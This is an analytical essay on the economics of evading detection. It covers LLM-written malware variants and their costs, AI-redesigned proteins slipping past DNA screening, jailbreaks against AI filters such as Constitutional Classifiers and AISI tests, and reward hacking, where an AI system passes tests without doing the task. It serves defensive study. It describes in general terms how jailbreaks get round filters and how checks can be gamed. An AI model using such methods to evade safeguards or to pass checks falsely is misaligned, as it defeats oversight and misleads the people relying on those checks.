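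File reputation makes producing many variants work against the attacker. A security product sends its maker the hash of each program it scans. The maker then knows how many computers have the file, when it first appeared and often where it came from. A popular text editor may be on millions of computers, while a file that a malware server made for one victim has never appeared anywhere else. Because that file is new, the product can warn the user about it or block it.

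An attacker with a cheap generator can give everyone a different file, but each file then looks suspicious because it is rare. If many people get the same file, one hash can block it everywhere once an analyst has seen it. Reputation can even help against the spy in the earlier example, who spends $50,000 on a variant for a single company, because the product can detect that nobody else has the file even though no signature for it exists.

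The main difficulty is that many legitimate files are also new. If a group of users encounters 1,000 previously unseen programs in a day and 10 are malicious, a product that blocks all 1,000 stops the malicious ones but raises 990 false alarms. These would most affect small software companies and people who write programs for their own use. The product can reduce false alarms by allowing files that carry a known company's digital signature, a cryptographic proof of who published them. Attackers then have a reason to steal the keys that make these signatures, or to work through programs already trusted on the computer.

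## Variants written by generative models

A language model can write a whole program again for each victim, whereas a mutation engine only disguises an existing one. Two of the model's versions may use different methods. As with metamorphic viruses, running them in an emulator may then reveal no fixed body for a signature to match.

Language models can hardly reduce the effort of making each additional variant, because mutation engines had already brought it close to zero by 1992. They could still help attackers who can't build an engine but can write instructions for a model. If a model's variants have very little in common, each signature will also catch fewer of them.

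### Two hundred working programs

Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, measured how much a model's variants differ and what they cost. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write a file-stealing program in Lua, a small programming language. A short main program loads three modules and runs them in order. The first finds files of a given type, the second encrypts them, and the third sends them to a server. Attackers who use Lua can distribute the source text, so a scanner examines exactly what the model wrote.

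A second copy of the model wrote tests for each of the three modules. If a module failed, the first copy received the error message and tried again. The finished program then had to send every target file to a dummy server, where the researchers' software decrypted the files and compared them with the originals byte by byte. The researchers counted only programs that passed, so broken code could not inflate the measured variety.

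For the first 100 programs, the instructions described only the task. For the other 100, Hortea and colleagues also told the model to vary its approach and gave it a growing list of the approaches it had already used. The model finished 79 programs in the first group without corrections, and 63 in the second.

### How different the programs were

Hortea and colleagues used two measures of difference. The first, structural distance, treats a program as a tree in which each operation branches into its parts. The distance between two programs is the smallest number of node additions, removals and replacements needed to turn one tree into the other, divided by the number of nodes in the larger tree. For example, *a* + *b* has three nodes and *a* + *b* × *c* has five. Adding two nodes turns the first into the second, so the distance is 2/5, or 0.4.

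The second measure, semantic distance, is meant to capture what the code does. A separate model, trained on a large amount of code, turns each program into a long list of numbers, and similar programs should get lists that point in similar directions. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For example, the lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8, so their distance is 0.2.

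The table gives the average distance between two programs in the same group.

| Part of the program | Structural distance, task only | Structural distance, told to vary | Semantic distance, task only | Semantic distance, told to vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Encrypting them | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Sending them | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Main program | 0.085 | 0.38 | 0.025 | 0.14 |

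The model varied its code a good deal even without being told to. Telling it to vary the code made the largest difference to the main program, which had otherwise been nearly identical every time. The encryption also changed. Of the 100 programs written without the instruction, 89 used the same general type of cipher, while no two of those written with it used the same design.

Antivirus companies often sort new files into families by similarity, so that one analyst can deal with many files at once. Hortea and colleagues tried this with a standard clustering method, which groups programs that have enough close neighbours and leaves the rest ungrouped. Among the programs that the model had been told to vary, clustering by structure left 93% of the file-finding modules, 88% of the encryption modules and 90% of the main programs ungrouped, but only 2% of the sending modules.

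These percentages depend heavily on how close two programs must be to count as neighbours. For each type of module, Hortea and colleagues chose the limit that gave the most clearly separated clusters, which was 0.125 for the file-finding modules and 0.35 for the sending modules. A wider limit would have left fewer file-finding modules ungrouped, but the clusters might have been less useful.

When Hortea and colleagues grouped the same programs by semantic distance, all 100 versions of each of the three modules fell into a single cluster. They see this as a danger because a defender's model could not tell the variants apart. But a defender who only wants to recognise the family may not need to tell them apart. It matters more whether harmless programs would fall into the same cluster, and the experiment did not include any.

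### One to three patterns for a hundred programs

Hortea and colleagues then looked for ordinary signatures. They split each program into tokens, which are single words and symbols, and searched for runs of one to ten tokens that many programs shared. To reduce false alarms, they ignored runs containing only Lua's keywords, operators and standard names.

A single run caught all 100 versions of the sending module, and another caught all 100 main programs, whether or not the model had been told to vary them. The other modules needed at most three runs per group of 100. Hortea and colleagues describe the variety as "wide but shallow". The versions shared text mostly where the parts of the program connect, such as the file names that the main program uses to load the modules and the name of the function that sends the data.

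Hortea and colleagues explain that the model treated the connections between modules as fixed. But their own instructions had largely fixed these connections by naming the module files and describing how the modules should work together. An attacker could ask for new names in every program. The researchers also warn that a program written in one piece would have no such connections, though they did not test one.

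Some of the shared features seem to have come from the model's tendencies instead. When the instructions described only the task, all 100 sending modules used the same connection type, text encoding, and ten-second time limit. When the instructions also asked for variation, 92% of the programs used the same new encoding. A defender might be able to use such features as invariants, but many legitimate programmers use the same models, so their code may share them.

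Hortea and colleagues also chose each pattern after seeing all the programs it had to catch. Their results therefore show that a shared pattern existed, but not that an analyst would have chosen it from the first few samples. A fairer test would be to pick a pattern from ten programs and count how many of the other 90 it catches. A pattern based on names that the instructions require would catch all 90, but only until the attacker changed the instructions.

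### What a newly written program costs

Hortea and colleagues put the cost at $0.41 for a program in the first group and $0.73 for one in the second. These figures assume a discount for instructions sent to the model repeatedly. Without the discount, the costs are $0.44 and $1.16. The second group cost more mainly because the list of earlier approaches made the instructions 3 to 16 times as long.

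The true cost was probably somewhat higher, because the cost table seems to leave out the calls to the model that wrote the tests. The table covers 419 calls for the first group and 447 for the second, which are exactly the numbers of calls that wrote the programs. Writing the tests took another 326 and 344 calls.

Older generators were much cheaper to run than language models. One program costs $0.73, as much as about 2,400 scans did at Scan4You's monthly rate. Language models reduce the attacker's fixed cost, *F*. To get the variety that made Zmist so complex to write, an attacker with a language model needs instructions, somewhere to test the programs, and a way around the model's safeguards against writing malware.

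Attackers who want to avoid those safeguards could run a model on their own computers, but very small models are not good enough. Hortea and colleagues tried seven, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). In 19,771 attempts at the file-finding module, five of the seven never produced a working one. The largest succeeded in 5.1% of its 2,480 attempts. A large distance can also result from bad code. The largest model's programs scored higher on both distance measures than those of Claude Opus 4.6 because they contained stray text and calls to functions that do not exist.

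If a variant costs $0.73 and a signature costs $200, the break-even coverage is 99.635%. Catching all 100 programs in a test is too little evidence that a signature reaches this level, because a signature that misses 3% of variants still catches 100 in a row about one time in 20. To be equally confident of 99.635% coverage, a defender would need to see the signature catch about 820 variants in a row. With a $10 rule written by a model and checked by a person, the break-even coverage falls to 92.7%, and about 40 in a row would be enough.

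Even a signature that matched every variant would help the defender less here than one did against the $20,000 generator in the earlier example. If the signature depends only on names in the instructions, the attacker can replace the generator by editing a few lines. The defender needs a signature based on behavior the program can't work without, but a program that steals files mostly reads files and sends data, so the signature could also match backup programs.

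### Rewriting existing malware

In *LLMalMorph*, Akil, Li and colleagues (2025) tested variants of real malware on commercial antivirus products. They started with the source code of ten malicious Windows programs, including four kinds of ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files and demands payment. They used Codestral, a freely available model with 22 billion parameters, on a server with one graphics card.

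The model rewrote one function at a time, following one of six broad instructions, such as making the code more efficient or using different encryption software. The researchers recompiled the program after each rewrite and counted the result as a new variant. This produced 618 variants, but many differed from the previous one by only one function.

Akil and colleagues submitted the variants to VirusTotal, a website that checks a file with dozens of antivirus products. They also recorded the sequence of requests each variant made to Windows, and counted the variant as working if its sequence closely matched the original's. The last column of the table covers only variants detected by fewer products than the original was.

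| Malware | Products that detected the original | Products that detected the average variant | Less-detected variants that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exeinfector | 72.0% | 40.7% | 75.0% |
| RansomWar | 65.7% | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| HiddenVNC | 76.5% | 64.7% | 75.0% |
| Dexter | 83.0% | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Fungus | 73.6% | 63.2% | 31.5% |
| Conti | 65.3% | 63.7% | 19.6% |
| Babuk | 71.8% | 70.3% | 30.0% |

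For 449 of the 618 variants (73%), fewer products detected the variant than the original. For Fungus, the chance that a randomly chosen product would miss the malware rose from about 26% to 37%. That increase is useful to a criminal who attacks many people who use different products, but most products still detected the average variant of every program in the table except Exeinfector.

Some changes made detection more likely. Exeinfector's detection rate on a second scanning service rose from 27% to 41% after the model tried to make the code harder to understand. Akil and colleagues suspect the model had added a well-known trick for interfering with analysis, which scanners already looked for.

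The model's code often failed to compile, and one of the researchers repaired it by hand. The repairs took 13.67 hours in total, or 1.3 minutes per variant, which comes to about 88 cents each at $40 an hour. But they only made the code compile, and many of the compiled variants no longer did what the original did. Repairing a less-detected variant took 1.6 minutes on average. Only one in five of the less-detected Conti variants worked, so each working one would have taken about eight minutes of repairs, or just over $5 of labour.

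Malguise, an older kind of tool that alters compiled programs without a language model, evaded detection almost as well. Akil and colleagues ran four of the programs through it. VirusTotal's products detected the language model's variants less often than Malguise's for three of the four, by an average of 3.8 percentage points, and slightly more often for the other. The comparison is rough because Malguise made only one variant of each program and was designed to evade a different detector.

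These detection rates measure how well existing signatures catch new variants, not how many of the 618 variants a new signature would catch, which is the coverage *q* in the cost argument. That coverage could be high, since successive variants shared most of their code. Hortea and colleagues measured what the variants had in common but did not run them through antivirus products. Neither experiment therefore tested a full round, in which a defender writes a signature and the attacker uses a model to try to evade it.

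### AI-written malware outside the laboratory

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) describes 405 malicious files with some connection to AI, collected by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Some contained code written by a language model, and others were ordinary malware with the name of an AI product. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers. Many of the others were demonstrations by researchers or files that companies had uploaded to test their defences. Unit 42 said that Palo Alto Networks' products had blocked every sample directed at a customer.

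The search could easily have missed attackers who produce many variants. Unit 42 looked for exact file hashes, so if a criminal had sent each victim a newly written version, none of those versions would have matched the one in the collection. The records from customers' computers also cover only December 2024 to June 2025, so they provide little evidence about newer models.

Seven of the 12 files were versions of the FunkSec ransomware, compiled within six days. Unit 42 thinks this pace suggests help from a language model. The pace is slow compared with that of Securitysuite or Storm, but their files were mostly repacked copies. The FunkSec versions may have contained more substantial changes to the code.

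The most widespread of the 12 was a fake recipe program that reached more than 50 organisations as the same file rather than as variants. A company's valid digital signature, since revoked, at first made it look legitimate to scanners. Unit 42's products then detected that few other programs on customers' computers came from that company, and that the file's contents looked compressed or encrypted.

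Arctic Wolf, another security company, collected a much larger set of 22,331 files from malware databases between February 2025 and February 2026, choosing files that showed signs of AI use. Signature-based antivirus products had missed 39% of them at the time. Some of the files could not run, including several that crashed immediately because they tried to load a well-known hacking tool as if it were a code library. The 39% figure may therefore overstate how well language models evade signatures, since antivirus companies have little reason to write signatures for programs that do nothing.

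Arctic Wolf found the files using its own pattern rules, which matched traces such as tutorial-style comments, emoji and leftover citation marks from a chatbot's web search. The rules would miss code if the attacker had removed these traces, so the collection probably overrepresents careless attackers. Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4% of the files to known groups or targeted attacks.

Arctic Wolf's collection of AI-written files averages 61 a day, compared with the 4.5 million files a day that Microsoft reported blocking in 2025. Arctic Wolf did not try to count every AI-written file, but the gap is so large that older methods such as repacking probably still produce most new variants.

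Both companies sell products that they say detect this malware, so they have an interest in presenting it as a real threat that their customers can handle. Unit 42's leaders sound more worried than one would expect from its file counts. In CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, Sam Rubin, a senior vice president, called the change "a generational shift in cybersecurity". His concern came from the team's tests of the newest models and from attacks in which criminals used AI tools. Such tools can help with many other parts of an attack, so he could be right even if AI-written variants remain easy to detect.

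### Designed proteins and DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order also check for variants of known threats. When a laboratory orders a genetic sequence, often a gene for a particular protein, screening software compares it with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. According to *Beyond sequence similarity*, the software flags an order if its best match is a known sequence of concern. This works like a similarity rule in an antivirus scanner, and it mainly covers known threats and their close variants.

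The software does well on ordinary tests. For *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, the American standards institute NIST sent developers a set of sequences without saying which were dangerous. Every tool detected more than 95% of the dangerous ones and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly.

Proteins with different sequences can do the same job, and AI design tools can propose new sequences for an existing protein. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such redesigned proteins would evade biosecurity screening software. The team generated roughly 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

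Before any updates, the four screening tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. Their results differed greatly, and press coverage reported that one tool missed more than 75% of the potential toxins. An earlier version of the study, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that after the developers updated their software, the tools flagged an average of 97% of the designs that computer predictions rated more likely to work. The 97% does not apply to all 76,000 designs.

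At 97% coverage, about one design in 33 still gets through, and a computer can generate designs cheaply. But Wittmann and colleagues made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the designs that got through would be harmful. A news report quoted in Schneier's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race* said that many would fail to fold into the right shape.

Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, studied this question with harmless proteins and concluded that current design tools could not reliably rewrite a protein to evade screening while keeping its activity. They also found that testing the designs took significant time, skill and money, whereas a computer can test whether a new malware variant works almost immediately. Each additional protein design may cost very little, but the cost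 of getting one that works and evades screening includes the laboratory work on all the designs that fail.

An attacker who cannot obtain the screening software can find out whether a design passes only by ordering it, and many companies check their customers as well as the sequences. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried to produce malicious proteins, according to Science News. This is reassuring, but it also means there is almost no evidence of how the software performs against a determined attacker.

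The defenders needed much longer to respond than antivirus companies do. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, the team spent ten months discreetly developing the update and distributing it to DNA companies around the world. They could work this way because researchers had found the weakness before anyone was known to have used it. If an attacker had found it first, ten months could have been far too long. The case for reacting to attacks also assumes that no single attack is catastrophic, which may not hold for an attack that uses a dangerous protein.

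*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* reports that two of the four updated tools also reliably detected a further type of disguise without any changes, and that the other two improved after an upgrade. This suggests that defenders do not always need a new update for each new disguise. The study still recommends other kinds of screening, because design tools are improving. One option is to judge a sequence by what its protein would do, which an attacker can't change without losing the intended effect. But software would have to predict that effect from the sequence alone, even for proteins unlike any studied so far.

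Some laboratories can avoid this screening because their equipment lets them make a designed protein without ordering from a DNA company. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), Diggans pointed to a 2023 US executive order that encouraged the makers of such equipment to check who their customers are.

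## Filters on what AI models are asked and what they answer

DNA companies check each order before they fill it. Companies that run language models can likewise check each question before the model answers it, and they can also check the answer as the model writes it. A jailbreak is a wording or trick that gets past these safeguards. In the cost model, each new wording of a forbidden question is a variant, and each one that gets a useful answer is an escape.

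### Why a list of phrases catches so little

Suppose a company doesn't want its model to explain how to pick locks, so its filter blocks every question that contains "pick a lock". A user can vary four parts of the question:

| Part of the question | Possible wordings |
|---|---|
| Opening | How do I, Explain how to, Show me how to, Teach me to, What's the best way to |
| Action | pick, open, defeat, bypass, release |
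| Object | a lock, a padlock, a deadbolt, a door, a latch |
| Circumstance | without a key, after losing the key, with simple tools, quietly, from outside |

This gives 625 questions, and only 25 of them contain "pick a lock". The phrase therefore covers 4% of the questions, and a user who chooses a wording at random gets past it 96% of the time. The company could list all 25 combinations of action and object, but one is "open a door", which also appears in many harmless questions. Normalising the text turns "p1ck a l0ck" back into "pick a lock" but leaves "release a latch" unchanged.

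Someone questioning a language model only needs the model to understand, whereas a spammer has to write something that a person will read and believe. Current models understand almost any wording. If the model knows 20 languages, the user in the example has 12,500 questions to choose from. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the safeguards of leading AI systems, says that a more capable model may even be easier to attack, for instance when the user writes in a language or code that a weaker filter can't read.

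### What a trained filter changes

A classifier learns from many examples of allowed and forbidden text, and the company blocks any text the classifier scores above a threshold. A good classifier can recognise that "release a latch without a key" means much the same as "pick a lock", even if nobody listed the phrase. It can also learn to block questions about making mustard gas while letting a student ask about the gas's use in the First World War.

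Adding a phrase to a filter's list takes a minute, and checking for it costs almost nothing. A classifier, by contrast, needs thousands of examples and has to run on every conversation. If it misses something, the company usually has to retrain it and test it again for false alarms, because retraining can change its decisions about other texts. The cost of an update, *S*, is therefore much higher than for a phrase, and each update has to catch far more variants to justify it.

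### Using cheap variants to train the filter

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a filter can learn from a handful of successful attacks. They used six known attack strategies against three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their best method works as follows:

1. The company finds at least one successful attack of each kind. Peng and colleagues assumed that it could do this by reviewing answers after users had received them.
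2. A language model reads the example, summarises how it works, and writes a new attack in the same style that asks for something else. It makes 1,000 attempts for each strategy.
3. The company retrains the filter that checks incoming questions, using the original attacks, the generated ones and ordinary harmless questions.
4. It then adjusts the threshold so that the filter refuses about as many harmless questions as before.

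With one example of each strategy, the retrained filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by an average of 99.6%, so one in 250 previously successful attacks would still work. Peng and colleagues also tested altered versions of the strategies, such as a request in a different code from the one in the example. The filter cut the success rate of these attacks by 93.6%, which would leave 16 in 250.

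The generated attacks accounted for most of the improvement. About 12% of attacks across both tests succeeded when the filter learned only from the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it also learned from 1,000 generated attacks per strategy. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 77 attempts per success instead of eight. At an assumed tenth of a cent per generated attack, the company would pay a dollar per strategy. The defender is generating variants as an attacker would, and each one raises the filter's coverage.

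Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns, which are closer to a phrase list. After a single example, these patterns reduced attacks of the same kind more than fifteenfold. They lost much more of their effect on the altered attacks than the retrained filter did, as expected of patterns that match wording.

The altered attacks all used the six strategies that the filter had already seen, so the experiment does not show how it would do against an entirely new strategy. Attackers who know how the company retrains its filter might also design attacks around it, much as worm writers can plant misleading strings. Peng and colleagues add that reacting quickly may not be enough if a single answer can cause great harm.

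### Training a filter from written rules

A company can also generate training examples before anyone attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. For example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.

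A language model without the usual training to refuse then wrote both allowed and forbidden questions and answers. Other programs translated them, reworded them and put them into the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers trained two classifiers on the results, together with a large set of harmless questions. One classifier checks the question, and the other scores the answer after each new piece of text, so it can stop the model before the answer is complete.

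Sharma and colleagues were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all questions about a subject. A universal jailbreak resembles a mutation engine because it may take a lot of work to find, but the attacker can then reuse it on many questions with little extra effort. Without one, a person who needs many answers has to get past the filter separately for each. If a project needs ten answers and each has an independent 60% chance of getting through, all ten get through only 0.6% of the time. A patient attacker could, however, keep rewording the questions that failed.

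Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for each report. About 183 actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

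But this version of the filter refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, and almost any filter can stop attacks if it is allowed to refuse that much. The successful reports are also weaker evidence of the filter's weaknesses than they seem. Many testers reworded a dangerous question until it sounded harmless, or asked for very long answers that picked up points in the automatic grading. Sharma and colleagues think that many of these answers would have been much less useful than those of an unprotected model, just as a virus repacked to evade detection may no longer run.

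Anthropic then built a version for everyday use and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated attacks, according to its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase too small to rule out chance. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost.

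People did better than the generated attacks. In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a protected model. Over seven days, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours and sent more than 300,000 messages. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another had come very close.

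At $40 an hour, 3,700 hours would cost $148,000, but that includes the hours of participants who failed. Anthropic also made the search easier than it would normally be. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the filter unchanged for the whole week, so participants could keep working on the same weaknesses.

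### A cheaper filter

Further tests found two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could split a question into harmless-looking pieces for the model to put together, or have the model replace dangerous terms in its answer with innocent ones. The filter on answers then detected nothing suspicious, because it checked each answer without the question.

Such disguises also give the attacker worse answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two attacks of this kind while a model answered difficult science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two results suggests that someone could find a disguise that does less damage.

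Anthropic replaced the two filters with one that reads the answer together with the question. This worked better but took 50% more compute to run. The company then added a first check that takes little compute and passes only suspicious conversations to the larger filter. In the final version, this check is a probe, a small calculation that uses numbers the protected model has already produced while writing. It sends about 5.5% of conversations to the larger filter.

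The table shows how each design did against paid testers. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Attempts per serious jailbreak | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for question and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 53,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
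| One filter for both | 2 | 226,000 | 113,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 114,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 1 | 198,000 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found only one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find and was not universal. Testers had found four universal jailbreaks against the separate filters, and reported an average of 27 hours for each. The UK AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that experts using automated tools had found universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that such experts have also found them for Anthropic's design with a small filter and a larger one.

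The final version has the best record in the table, but one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is very little evidence. If this version were no better than the design with two filters in a row, there would still be about a 48% chance of testers finding at most one. If it were only as good as the separate filters, the chance would be 12%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but they aren't, because testers learn from each one. The final version is probably better than the first design.

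The savings are much clearer. Anthropic says the final version adds roughly 1% to the computing cost of one of its large models. A company that spends $1 million a month on running a model would pay about $10,000 for the new filter, compared with $237,000 for the 2025 version. Anthropic also reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The separate filters in the table already refused only 0.073%, so most of that drop came before the redesign.

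### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, using questions about biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes for the first system, because a publicly known jailbreak worked, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new one. At an assumed $150 an hour, the cost of finding a jailbreak rose from $25 to more than $1,050.

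The institute had nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It expected beginners to need far longer than its experts, so a safeguard that took the experts seven hours to break may stop many inexperienced people, but it would do little to stop a government or a well-funded criminal group.

Companies also protect some subjects much better than others. In one example from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a model took five hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies, who leads the institute's team that simulates attacks, found only a weak connection between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. Most of the difference in resistance came from how much work a company had put into its safeguards.

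The newest figure, from May 2026, is about six hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team took that long to get hacking tips from OpenAI's latest ChatGPT. This is close to the earlier seven hours, but the two figures are for different subjects, and hacking is probably harder to filter because security staff ask many of the same questions. Comparing the figures therefore can't show whether safeguards have become stronger or weaker since 2025.

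These times may also leave out some obstacles a real attacker would face. OpenAI has said it switched off some safeguards and enforcement for the institute's testers so that they could examine parts of the system separately. An ordinary user who kept triggering the filter for seven hours might have been banned long before finding a jailbreak.

### What an attempt costs when the provider is watching

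A malware author can test a thousand variants in private and release only the one that works, but someone attacking a model on a company's servers has to send every attempt to the company. The company sees the failed attempts and can use them to find the attacker or retrain the filter before any attempt succeeds.

Suppose an attacker pays *m* to reword a question and *a* for a new account, and the company closes an account after *k* blocked attempts. If the filter blocks nearly everything, each attempt costs about *m* + *a*/*k*. If a program rewords questions for one cent each, accounts cost $20 and the company closes them after 20 blocked attempts, each attempt costs about $1.01, with $1 going to the account and one cent to the rewording.

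Tests of the final version of Anthropic's filter give a rough idea of how many attempts an attacker might need. Testers made 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds. At $40 an hour, each attempt cost about 35 cents in labour.

| Who makes the attempts | Cost per attempt | Cost of 198,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A program, with no risk of losing accounts | $0.01 | $1,980 |
| A person paid $40 an hour, with no risk of losing accounts | $0.35 | $69,000 |
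| A program that loses a $20 account every 20 attempts | $1.01 | $200,000 |
| A program that loses a $200 account every 20 attempts | $10.01 | $2 million |

If retraining and testing the filter costs the company $20,000, an attacker whose program loses no accounts spends far less than the company. Losing a $20 account every 20 attempts raises the attacker's spending to ten times the company's. The estimate of 198,000 attempts is based on a single jailbreak, but the attacker would still spend twice as much as the company if the true number were five times lower. The weakest assumption is that a program's attempts are as good as a person's, since they could be much worse or, with a well-designed search, much better.

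Identity checks work by raising *a*. A new email address costs almost nothing, while a payment card or an official document in another person's name costs money and carries some legal risk. Attackers can also steal real customers' accounts, which lowers the price again.

Rate limits mainly slow the attacker down. At 200 questions a day, one account would need 990 days to make 198,000 attempts, but 100 accounts would need about ten days. A limit on each account therefore does little unless new accounts are expensive, though it gives the company more time to respond to a slower attacker.

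Closing accounts also limits how many attempts an attacker gets from each one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that the model passes only if it resists all *n* attempts. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its tests with jailbreaks for hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but only a 23% chance in three. The real chances should be lower, because OpenAI also uses classifiers and reviews conversations afterwards.

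Closing every account that repeatedly triggers the filter could shut out legitimate users. Suppose the limit is 20 blocked messages a month and a customer sends 100 messages a day. If the filter blocks 0.05% of them, it stops an average of 1.5 a month, far below the limit. But if a chemist's ordinary questions trigger the filter 1% of the time, it stops 30 a month, and the chemist loses the account. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms increased more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

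A company can respond less drastically by treating suspicious accounts more strictly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra can refuse a wider range of questions when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. A chemist who sets off the filter too often would then lose some useful answers but keep the account. The model would refuse more of an attacker's questions after the first few failures, so each later success would take more work than the early ones.

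### Models that anyone can download

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy. The company sees none of the questions and has no account to close, so *a* is zero and the user pays only for the computing time of each attempt. The user can also test as many wordings as they like without giving the company any examples to learn from.

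Users of open-weight models usually don't need to search for a wording that the model will answer. The UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and the user can switch off any separate filter. Removing these safeguards is a one-off cost, like building a mutation engine. If it costs $500 and the user then asks 10,000 questions, it adds five cents to each. Davies estimated that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

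The company can't repair the weakness afterwards either. It can publish a safer version, but people who already have the old one can keep using it. Antivirus companies can send new signatures to their customers' computers, but here the attacker owns the computer that runs the filter, so even a free update with perfect coverage would make no difference.

Filters on closed models therefore mainly restrict access to abilities that open models don't have yet. The institute cites outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. Someone who can't get past a closed model's filter may only have to wait that long for an open model with similar abilities. The institute argues that the delay is still valuable because governments and companies can use it to prepare.

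Developers of open models can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of them by removing certain harmful material from the training data. The institute describes early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills while it keeps the useful ones. Users can't get an answer by rewording a question if the model never learned it. It is still unclear how precisely developers can remove only the dangerous knowledge, since much of it also matters for medicine and ordinary research.

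## When the AI system itself searches for what passes

An AI system can get past a check without any attacker. Suppose a company asks a language model to fix a bug and has it keep trying until its program passes a set of tests. In effect, the company is searching for a program that passes the tests, and that program may not fix the bug. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score without doing the task as its developers intended.

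### What the search costs

If the check wrongly passes one bad output in 10,000, the chance that at least one of *n* independent bad outputs passes is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. The costs below assume 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per output and $10 per million tokens.

| Bad outputs | Chance that at least one passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | $1 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | $10 |
| 10,000 | 63% | $100 |
| 30,000 | 95% | $300 |

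In terms of the earlier inequality, *m* is one cent and *q* is 99.99%, so an escape costs $100 on average. If each repair to the check costs $200, the break-even coverage is 99.995%, which even this check does not reach.

Real outputs are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows this with a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solves an average mathematics problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The measured rates give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

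The same thing can happen with bad outputs. Suppose the check passes one bad output in 1,000 on one task in ten, and none on the other nine. The average is still one in 10,000. But if a system produces 10,000 bad outputs on a randomly chosen task, the chance that at least one passes is about 10%, instead of the 63% it would be if every task had the average rate. More tries on the same task barely raise that chance. A system that works on many different tasks will still reach a weak one before long, since there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 tasks has the weakness.

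Adding more checks may help less than expected, for a similar reason. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language model judges.

If an output that passes costs a malware author $100 on average, but only one in 50 of those outputs does what the author wants, each useful one costs an average of $5,000. When a model is rewarded for passing tests, a broken program that passes earns the same reward as a working one. The defender therefore loses the protection that came from needing a working program, which mattered a great deal against viruses.

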